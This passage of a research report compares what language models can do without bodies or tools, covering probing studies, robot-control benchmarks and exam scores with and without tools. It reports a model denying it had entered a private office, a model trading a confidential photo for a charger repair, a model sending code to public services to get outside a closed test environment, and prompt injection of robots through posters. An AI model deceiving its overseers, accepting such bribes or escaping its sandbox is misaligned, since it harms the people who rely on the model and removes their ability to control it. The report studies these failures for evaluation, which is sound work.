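| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.373 | 0.703 | 0.807 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.301 | 0.717 | 0.846 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0.277 | 0.760 | 0.839 |
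| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.273 | 0.517 | 0.300 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.264 | 0.755 | 0.868 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.256 | 0.719 | 0.883 |

Larger models gave better ratings, but the properties they listed were no more human-like. Ratings of the senses improved most. Llama 3.1, which was trained on text, scored −0.161 with 8 billion weights and 0.729 with 70 billion. This improvement did not require training on images, and Qwen3 8B rated the senses much better than Qwen3-VL 8B, its counterpart with image training. Ratings of movement did not improve reliably with size, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.119. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that movement is the weakest area.

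Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant information but, when answering freely, don't use it as people do. To check this, they examined two small Google models with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into simpler features. For most dimensions, they found a feature whose activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. When they strengthened a feature linked to social content, the share of social properties in the model's answers rose by 14.7 percentage points.

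### Being different and being less able

These results do not show that lacking a body makes models less able to write software or plan an attack, as a defender of the missing-body argument might claim. In the free-listing experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the most capable models in the study, came 15th and 17th out of 21, while Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, came fourth. A test that ranks models in this order does not measure those abilities.

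This is unsurprising, because the question of what "justice" brings to mind has no correct answer. People with different bodies also differ in this way. For example, blind participants gave higher ratings for touch than sighted participants did.

The ratings are a fairer test of knowledge. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how strongly they experienced things, the models kept replying that they had no biological body. The researchers therefore asked how strongly human beings experience those things, which is a question with an answer. A low correlation for torso movements shows that a model has misjudged something about people, but not that it would misjudge whether a flowerpot will fall off a shelf. To find that out, researchers need either problems about the physical world with correct answers or a way to examine how a model solves such problems.

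### Maps inside models

In one of the first detailed studies, in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple program that looks for a particular piece of information in a model's internal activity. Using only that activity, the probe could identify which squares were empty and which player's disc was on each of the others.

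A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers altered the model's internal activity to represent a different board. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. This suggests that Othello-GPT was keeping track of the game and had not just memorised which moves tend to follow others. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that the board was easier to read if the probe classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

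Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar maps in models trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama 2 models the names of places and of historical people and events, and used probes to recover approximate locations and dates from the models' internal activity. So the models had learned a rough map of the world and a timeline from text alone. But recovering a map doesn't show that a model uses it when someone asks for directions.

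In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models use image-related activity when reasoning about text. They studied ten models trained on both text and images. For each model, they calculated the difference between its average internal activity for text and for images, which gave them a direction in the space of possible activity. They then removed the part of the model's activity that lay along this direction while it worked on problems written entirely in words.

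Altering an internal direction linked to image training in Chameleon-7B reduced the model's accuracy at following instructions for moving around a grid by 27.6 percentage points. Accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points, so the change had not just damaged the whole model. None of 101 randomly chosen directions had a comparable effect. Chameleon was therefore using something linked to its image training to reason about space, even when there was no image.

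Zhang and colleagues also tested related models that had learned only from text. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, an older text-only model, lowered accuracy on the grid problems by only 2 points. In text-only Qwen models, removing it lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 18.5 to about 34 points more than on symbolic tasks. Training on images seems to have given Chameleon a way to handle space that LLaMA-7B lacked, but the Qwen models had learned something similar from text, and image training only strengthened it.

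The study also shows why probe results call for caution. Two of the models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, can both interpret and generate images. Probes found spatial information in the activity associated with interpreting images, but removing it impaired the models broadly, not just in spatial reasoning. Only removing it from the activity associated with generating images harmed spatial reasoning specifically. Evidence from a probe alone, such as that for the map of the world, is therefore weaker than the evidence from Othello-GPT.

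### What training on images adds

The cleanest way to measure what a model loses by learning without images is to train two models that differ only in whether they receive images. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares such pairs at six model sizes. Both models in each pair learned from the same text in the same order, including text that accompanied images. One also received the images, while the other received blank padding of the same length. Both were then tested on problems written in words.

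On 15 general tests of language, knowledge, mathematics and coding, the two versions had nearly equal average scores. On 15 tests of spatial reasoning, the largest version with images scored 44.25% and the largest without scored 39.87%. This advantage varied with model size and was only about 1.2 points for two of the smaller pairs. Model size made much more difference than images, since the smallest version without images scored only 15.10%.

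Images helped most consistently with locating objects, navigating and planning. In one planning test, the model had to move blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. The largest version with images solved 27.6% of these problems, compared with 21.0% for the version without. The version with images stopped short of the goal less often but broke the rules more often, for example by trying to pick up a block with another on top of it. Averaged over training, images helped little with everyday physical knowledge. These models were small by current standards and there was only one pair at each size, so the exact differences might not hold for the largest models.

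Other comparisons give mixed results. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-32B did no better than the text-only Qwen3-32B on spatial puzzles described in words. When Qwen3-VL-32B also received pictures of the puzzles, its accuracy fell to 2.8%. By contrast, *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that extra spatial training raised a model's score on one test from 42.1 to 60.9 with images, but only to 50.2 with the images removed. However, the test used images, so it measured image interpretation as well as spatial reasoning.

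*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 3,892 questions about scenes described in detailed text. People averaged 74.42%, and guessing would give about 27%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.46%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a text-only model, scored 43.74% when it reasoned step by step and 37.06% when it did not. Gemini was trained on images, but it differs from DeepSeek in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of that training. In a closer comparison between two versions of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights, the one trained on images scored 45.45% and the text-only one scored 42.57%.

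DeepSeek's results were very uneven. It scored 85.8% on questions about how an observer or object had moved, slightly above people's 83%, but only 12% on outdoor navigation, where people scored 64.67%. On how hands interact with objects it scored 13.25%, worse than guessing, while people scored 71.5%. The lack of hands cannot fully explain this last result, because Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller text-only model, scored 51.75% on the same questions.

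Models can do well overall without being able to process images. *刚刚OpenRouter发布2026最值得关注的“开源F4”* (AI寒武纪, 2026), a Chinese review of freely downloadable models, reports that the text-only GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index that combines many tests of ability. This was the highest score of any freely downloadable model in June 2026, and only 5 points below Claude Fable 5, then one of the leading proprietary models. MiniMax M3, which can also process images and video, scored 44. GLM-5.2 was especially strong at planning and writing software.

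GLM-5.2 is not a pure case of text-only training, though, because developers usually let such models practise running code and using software. It shows that a model can be highly capable without sight, but leaves open whether one can be without any interaction. Pure cases may also become rarer as more developers add images. The model that DeepSeek released in September 2026, for example, has built-in vision (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts…*).

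### LeCun's case that text is not enough

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks that made modern image recognition possible, is the best-known critic of relying on language to build AI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build a different kind of system at AMI Labs.

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun again argued that understanding the real world is much harder for machines than understanding language, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of a Korea Herald article. His evidence is that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself under all conditions, or a robot that can do a new task without training. Predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable,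 but most information about the real world is harder to predict. LeCun therefore proposes world models, systems that learn physical laws and causes and can predict what an action will do.

One reply is that driving tests more than knowledge of the physical world. A driver also has to interpret a changing scene and control a car in real time, and someone could fully understand braking distances and still drive badly. The teenager also has many years of experience seeing and moving before the first lesson. The example shows that current systems lack a skill, but not how much of that is due to a lack of understanding. The results from Othello-GPT and the Qwen models are also evidence against any claim that predicting sequences teaches a model nothing about the situations those sequences describe.

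Even if LeCun is right about robots and cars, that gives little support to the missing-body argument. He accepts that language models are good at programming, which is the main skill needed to attack computer systems. Text-trained models are most clearly weak at movement and some kinds of spatial reasoning, which should matter most for harm that requires handling objects or navigating unfamiliar places. World models are meant to remove those weaknesses, and if LeCun's approach succeeds, developers will be able to give future systems the physical understanding that text does not supply.

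## Language models given robot bodies

Connecting a language model to a robot is one way to test how much the lack of a body limited the model, and how easily a developer can remove that limit. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to build a machine that matches an adult at chess than one that matches a toddler at seeing and moving, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement are extremely complex but feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. If the paradox applies to language models, they should be good at programming a robot but bad at steering one.

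### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment with the company's Claude models. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then connected their own computers to the robot's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), wrote a program to steer the robot and used it to retrieve the ball. Finally, they tried to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

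The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long, though the exact difference means little with only one team of each kind. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, because there were several ways to do it and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of that advice, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. That team was quicker at writing a steering program, but its operators had to rely on occasional still images, while the other team's program showed live video.

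Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that experiment, could not do the tasks alone. In a second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to the newer Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took less than 10 minutes in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to make its models better at robotics in the meantime, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general improvements.

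Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but with poor control. People steering the robot by hand had learned to control the ball by watching it drift and adjusting the next push. However, neither human team managed to program the robot to fetch the ball, so having a body was not enough to solve that problem. A researcher with more robotics experience did manage to program it.

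These results fit Moravec's paradox well. Most of the work was reading documentation and writing code, which a model can learn from text. The robot also came with software that moved its legs, so neither phase tested whether Claude could make it walk.

### How a model and a controller share the work

Many robots combine a language model with a second network. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) calls the language model the orchestrator. The orchestrator interprets the request, reasons about the situation and decides on the next step, such as picking up a plate. The second network, a vision-language-action model, turns that instruction and the camera images into joint angles and gripper positions, which other software converts into motor commands. Google DeepMind and the robotics company Figure both use this arrangement. Google DeepMind's orchestrator, Gemini Robotics-ER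 1.5, is a version of Gemini with extra training in reasoning about physical situations.

One reason to divide the work is speed. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), controlling a legged robot in real time would have required about 83 commands per second, but the language models produced only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. So the researchers paused the simulation while a model chose its next command. Another reason is that a vision-language-action model learns from examples of robots moving, so it can supply some of the experience the language model lacks.

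Berman and colleagues tested 12 models from five developers, mostly in simulation, and varied how each model controlled the robot. The models either set the motor forces themselves, wrote a control program, trained a new controller by trial and error, or gave instructions to a ready-made one. The control method affected performance as much as the choice of model did. When models directly steered a robot arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, their success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. Every model did much better when it supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model whose proposed movements it could accept, edit or replace.

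But MolmoAct did even better without supervision, because the language models often overrode good movements. The best language models helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study overall, solved a significant share of them.

A developer can therefore make up much of the loss without retraining the language model. Berman and colleagues warn that tests of a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robot. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, a competent controller is an affordance that greatly increases a model's contextual capabilities.

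### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems handle real jobs, designed Butter-Bench to measure the orchestrator alone. Sharrock and colleagues used a small wheeled robot with a camera, lidar and its own software for mapping rooms and avoiding obstacles. The robot had no arms, so a language model could operate it with simple commands, such as driving forward, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map or sending a message. The full task was to bring someone butter, and five further tests covered parts of it. Each model attempted every task five times.

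Three people operated the same robot through a web page, using the same commands and without knowing the tasks or the building in advance. Their success shows that the robot was capable of the work. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for people and for four of the six models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
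| Find the delivered packages | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Identify the bag likely to hold butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the recipient takes the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 67 |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 95 |

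Some of the worst failures had little to do with movement. No model noticed that the recipient was missing from the marked place and asked where to go. Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived, then set off for its charger six seconds later. When Claude Opus 4.1 tried to get a better view of the packages, it overshot in both directions and then gave up, writing that it was lost. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% score for route planning mostly to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, regardless of walls, and repeated failures sometimes caused the robot to drift around the corner.

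Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro despite its extra training. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training does little for practical intelligence, but it may have improved a model that started out weaker than Pro. Google did not specify which version of Gemini it started from, and the robotics model's speed suggests that it may have been Flash, which is smaller than Pro.

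All of these models date from 2025, and five attempts per task is very few. The scores are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes these models made than of how far behind people models are now.

### Perception, dexterity and planning

A robot can fail because the model misinterprets what the camera shows, can't control a movement precisely, or chooses the wrong sequence of steps. These weaknesses protect against different kinds of harm.

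Perception matters most for finding and following people. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports a test in which models had to write software to make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts: building a map from video, working out the drone's position, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a photograph and following them. It then compared 15 models with programs its staff had written with AI assistance. In at least one of ten simulated runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat those programs on every part except building the map. On average, it did so on only three parts.

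On a real drone, Fable 5 was noticeably better than the staff's program at detecting and following the person. But errors in its map kept it from flying between rooms, and it once flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. These navigation failures are weak protection against misuse, because Andon Labs' own mapping program already worked, and someone with a similar program could combine it with the model's better tracking.

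Perception failures were also common in Berman and colleagues' trials with a real robot dog. Claude Opus 4.6 steered with the help of a mark at the centre of its camera image. It judged that a small bin to the left of the mark was out of the way, then walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot.

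Small pieces of information sometimes helped the models a great deal. When researchers gave models controlling the simulated arm a pointer that they could place on the camera image to get the name and distance of whatever was there, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Telling a model which direction the robot dog was facing improved navigation for every model tested. Most other visual aids made little difference, which suggests that the models mainly lacked a sense of direction and distance.

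Newer models are also better at using images. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions, older Claude models improved, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. Apparently the older models handled spatial information better in words than in pictures, while the newer ones used details in the pictures that the descriptions left out.

Sabotaging machinery, assembling a weapon and working in a laboratory all require dexterity. Language models rarely succeeded when they controlled the arm directly, which suggests that they had very little dexterity in mid-2026. Legs were even harder to control. The best models could write programs that kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, the length of the test, but no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

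However, a ready-made controller can supply dexterity, and these controllers are improving quickly. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes 15 everyday challenges for robots, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a dress shirt. Their designer, Benjie Holson, expected them to take years, but the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months.

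Planning matters most for harm that requires a robot to work for a long time without people, such as breaking into a building or maintaining other machines. The models had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had already done. In Berman and colleagues' trials, no model could guide the robot dog through one lap of an office corridor using its camera. Some missed the openings where they should have turned, and others turned too far and went back the way they had come.

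The researchers tested planning separately from perception by removing the camera and asking models to plan a whole route from a map. After a few practice runs, models could complete a simple L-shaped route. On a harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even once after 20 practice runs. They seem to have learned particular sequences of movements instead of a general method for planning routes.

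### Dangerous tasks on real robot arms

By the autumn of 2026, general-purpose models had become much better at operating robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test that the group Robocurve published in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each controlled a pair of real arms by issuing commands, while MolmoAct2, a specialised vision-language-action model, controlled the arms directly. Each model received five dangerous instructions, 20 times each. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll, putting a power bank in water and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into the same cup.

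Astra completed 60 of its 100 trials, Fable 5.1 completed 34 and MolmoAct2 completed 6. In July, supervision by a language model had usually made the original MolmoAct worse, but in these trials both language models did far better than its successor, MolmoAct2. The robot arms and tasks differed from those used in July, so comparing the results does not measure progress precisely. But *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) also cites two other studies in which Astra beat the best specialised models at handling objects.

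RoboHarm also shows that the models' inability to finish tasks prevented more of the dangerous actions than their refusals did. Astra refused on safety grounds twice, and 37 of its attempts failed because it could not finish the task. Fable 5.1 refused to stab the doll all 20 times, but it attempted all 80 trials of the other instructions and failed in 46. Such failures will prevent fewer dangerous actions as models improve.

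The test was small and used one wording for each instruction. Popular AI also notes that the surviving records do not fully establish what was in the containers or whether every appliance had power. The results show what the models attempted and completed, but not how dangerous each trial was.

Models have continued to improve since then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" and improvements in vision in tests before the models' release in November. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon taught a humanoid robot to play cornhole, a game of throwing beanbags at a hole in a board.

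A capable model still needs a suitable robot, and robots remain expensive for most purposes. According to Anthropic's summary of an index of work in the United States, robots could do three-quarters of physical job tasks, mostly in limited settings, but were cost-competitive with people for only 0.3%. This suggests that people will remain cheaper than robots for most physical work for now, though an attacker might be willing to pay more than an employer would.

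### The risks a body adds

Giving a model control of a robot can make it less safe even when it understands the relevant rules. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved helpfully, honestly and harmlessly when the situations were described in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

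Not all of the bad behaviour came from misunderstanding. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to reveal failures, so these figures don't predict how often failures would happen in a real home. But they show that a developer can't infer from a model's chat answers how safely it will operate a robot.

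Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory to study robot safety, argue that a robot has all the risks of the model that controls it and several more. Its actions may be impossible to undo. It may be able to alter its own hardware and remove safety devices. Switching off a harmful model could require people to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes, whereas a company can withdraw a chatbot centrally. Robots also give attackers another way to manipulate a model. Researchers have overridden the instructions of real robots with text on posters and bags.

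Alt and colleagues list larger dangers, which they call "intuitions", including robots that build copies of themselves and governments that can stage a coup without soldiers' agreement. Robots that copied themselves would need far more dexterity and planning ability than any model showed in these experiments. A robot army under human command would need less, because people could plan its operations and maintain its machines.

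Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, reach a similar view by examining policy. They divide the risks into physical, informational, economic and social, and compare them with existing US, UK and EU policies. They find that policies written for industrial robots and driverless cars leave gaps, and recommend compulsory testing, certification and clearer liability rules. This is evidence about how well governments have prepared, and does not establish how likely the harms are.

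### Whether a body could make AI safer

Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont who helped develop robots made of living cells, takes the opposite view. He told Farsight, a magazine about the future, that "without embodiment, AI is unsafe". He argued that a system understands cause and effect poorly unless it can push against the world and feel the world push back, and that a machine with no sense of its own fragility is dangerous because it has nothing at stake.

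Bongard's first reason is close to Ma and Narayanan's view that agents learn causes by acting, but Ma and Narayanan hold that a digital environment can be enough. The robot experiments give Bongard's reason some support. In Butter-Bench, a model tried to drive the wheeled robot down stairs. It began to avoid stairs once the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, though poor steering still sometimes took the robot over the edge. A system that had learned through a body might already have learned that body's limits.

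However, this danger arose only because the model controlled a robot. The same is true of the danger from the knife in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, since the models handled written versions of those situations well. Such failures are a reason not to put today's language models in charge of robots, but they do not show that a model is more dangerous without a robot.

Bongard offered no data for his second reason, and a sense of fragility could also make a system less safe. In a test, Sharrock and colleagues made models believe that the robot's battery was running low and its charger was broken, then offered to repair the charger in exchange for a photograph of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the photograph, although it may not have understood that the document was confidential. A system that truly cared about its survival would be more likely to accept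 such a bribe, and would have a reason to resist being switched off.

A test of Bongard's claim would compare two similar systems, only one of which had learned through a body it could damage. The language models in these experiments had all finished their main training before anyone gave them a robot, so their behaviour can't confirm or refute the claim. Alt and colleagues point out that if physical experience is an efficient way to learn some mental abilities, training models through robots could make them better at non-physical tasks too. Developers who trained models this way in the hope of making them more careful would then also be removing a limit on their learning.

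## The same models tested with and without tools

Most tools a developer can withhold from a language model are software, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, rather than robots. The cleanest way to measure what a model loses without these tools is to give it the same questions with and without them. Its weights are the same in both runs, so its size and training can't explain a difference in scores.

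This comparison measures how much a model's performance depends on having tools during the test. Because developers train current models to use tools, it doesn't measure how training without them would limit what a model learns. A model that had never had tools might do worse than these tests suggest. It might also do better, because a model that has learned to rely on a calculator may have had less practice at careful arithmetic.

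### An exam taken twice

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions, some with images, in dozens of subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's pre-release tests, describes the questions as difficult even for specialists and hard to answer with a quick internet search. A model tested without tools can only reason in text before it answers, while Anthropic's models tested with tools can also search the web, open pages, run code and write programs that call the other tools.

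The answers to a public exam tend to spread online, so Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the questions and has another model check the transcripts for copied answers. It also lets the model open only web addresses that have already appeared in its search results or on earlier pages. Anthropic added this rule after internal testing showed that a model free to open any address with its page-reading tool could send its own code to public web services, which would run the code outside the closed test environment and make whatever web requests it contained. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the model's reachable capabilities were larger than its list of tools implied, so a developer who allows a few tools may be allowing more than it intends.

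The scores in the table come from developers' own documents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the figures for the GPT models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published those for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). Anthropic published the rest. The last column gives the gain from tools as a percentage of the questions the model got wrong without them.

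| Model | Scores published | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (text questions only) | November 2025 | 23.9 | 44.9 | 21.0 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 43.1 | 57.2 | 14.1 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 7.8 | 15 |
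| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10 |

Tools helped every model, but they helped Kimi K2 Thinking most and Fable 5.1 least. One explanation is that a better model can recall or work out what a weaker one has to look up. OpenAI's models fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same as GPT-5.4 with tools (52.2% versus 52.1%) but higher without them (41.4% versus 39.8%).

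Another explanation is that the exam is running out of questions that tools can help with. Anthropic's best models have scored about 64% or 65% with tools since April, while their scores without tools have kept rising. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published evidence. Searching the literature can't help a model reach an answer that the literature contradicts. So the shrinking gain from tools doesn't prove that tools are becoming less useful in general.

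Developers also have an interest in high scores, but one outside test gave a result similar to Anthropic's figure of 57.8% for Fable 5 without tools. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 53% for the model, which refused to answer 9% of the questions. If Artificial Analysis counted the refusals as errors, and the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest, it would have scored about 58% by answering them all.

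### How much time withholding tools buys

The delay from withholding tools is the time between the release of an older model with tools and the release of the first newer model that matches it without them. Claude Opus models are convenient to compare first because each version has a similar place in Anthropic's range. Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scored 54.7% with tools. Without them, Opus 4.8 scored only 49.8%, but Opus 5 scored 56.6%. Opus 5 came out before September, so the delay was less than five months. However, Opus 5 without tools scored 1.3 points lower than Opus 4.8 with them.

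Withholding tools caused a longer delay for Anthropic's larger models, Fable and Mythos, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 7 April, scored 64.7% with tools. By 1 September, when Anthropic published the scores for Fable 5.1, the best score without tools had risen 4.1 points, from 56.8% to 60.9%. At that rate, a model without tools would close the remaining 3.8-point gap in mid-January 2027, about nine months after Mythos Preview appeared.

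These estimates are rough. Anthropic reported scores without tools of 59.0% for Mythos 5 in June and 57.8% for Fable 5 in September, although the two have the same weights, so a lead of a point or two means little. The limits on how much text a model could process also differed. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the test of Mythos Preview, gives a limit of 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) with tools, while Anthropic's later models had a limit of 1 million, which may have made them look slightly worse.

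A model without tools can outscore another developer's later model with tools, so the delay gained by withholding tools can be negative. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 52.2% with a search engine and a code interpreter. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 56.8% without tools 16 days earlier. However, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and the general public had to wait for Fable 5 in June, about seven weeks after GPT-5.5.

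Part of this lead probably came from size rather than the passage of time. Developers don't publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders often use price as a rough guide. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Mythos 5 cost about twice as much as Opus 4.8 for the same amount of text and half as much as Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview cost about four times as much as Opus 4.8. A developer with enough money can therefore replace tools with a bigger model.

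But the price of a model's text is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, compares two models on a programming test. Text from Opus 5.5 costs half as much as text from Fable 5.2. Yet Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting cost $12.82 per task, while Fable 5.2 achieved a nearly identical score at a lower setting for $6.72. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did at the next setting down.

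Models without tools can also compensate by thinking for longer. Anthropic reports that outsiders can't reproduce Mythos 5's no-tools score through its public service, because the model takes longer than the service's one-hour limit on some questions. Although this would be far too slow and expensive for a company with a million routine questions, the cost would be minor for someone who wanted one dangerous plan.

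Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the value of tools on a common scale, using computing power rather than time. Their paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published improvements that developers can add to a finished model, including tools, better prompts and software that breaks a task into steps. It estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each, which is how many times more computing power a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement. For example, if a model with a browser does as well as a model trained with five times the computing power, the browser has a gain of five.

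Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain of more than five, and some had a gain of more than 20. Adding them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If developers increase their training compute four- or fivefold each year, as they did in the early 2020s, a gain of five corresponds to a delay of about a year. The real delay would be shorter, because training methods improve too. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the models they studied are now very old. Their method also gives a different gain for each task, so no single number measures a tool's benefit.

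### Looking up, calculating and testing

A search engine supplies facts that a model never learned or can't recall. A code interpreter does long calculations without slips and lets the model test an answer, see what is wrong with it and try again. The model can do little of this testing on Humanity's Last Exam, because it gets no feedback when an answer is wrong.

In the BenchCAD test, a model sees pictures of a machine part from several angles and writes a program that draws the part in three dimensions. Its score is the volume its shape shares with the correct one, divided by the total volume the two shapes cover, so 1 is a perfect match. On 1,000 of these problems, Mythos 5 scored 0.379 without tools and 0.650 when Anthropic let it run the program, look at the resulting shape and crop the images. The tools let the model see its own mistakes without giving it new information about the part.

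GDP.pdf tests whether a model can find and combine information in long professional documents, such as dosage tables and financial filings. Mythos 5 met 72.7% of the graders' criteria without tools and 87.6% when it could crop images and run code. The difference may overstate how much the tools helped, because in the test without tools Anthropic cut short documents too large for its system.

By contrast, tools made little difference on MMMU Pro, a test of college-level questions with images. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 81.2% without tools and 83.2% with them.

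The next table estimates the time bought on four tests, meaning how many months after Mythos Preview's release a model without tools would match Mythos Preview with tools. It assumes that results without tools keep improving at the same rate as in the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. CharXiv Reasoning consists of questions about charts from scientific papers.

| Test | Mythos Preview without tools | Mythos 5 without tools | Mythos Preview with tools | Estimated time bought (months) |
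|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning | 86.2 | 88.9 | 92.5 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8 | 59.0 | 64.7 | 7 |
| GDP.pdf | 70.3 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 13 |
| BenchCAD | 0.356 | 0.379 | 0.610 | 23 |

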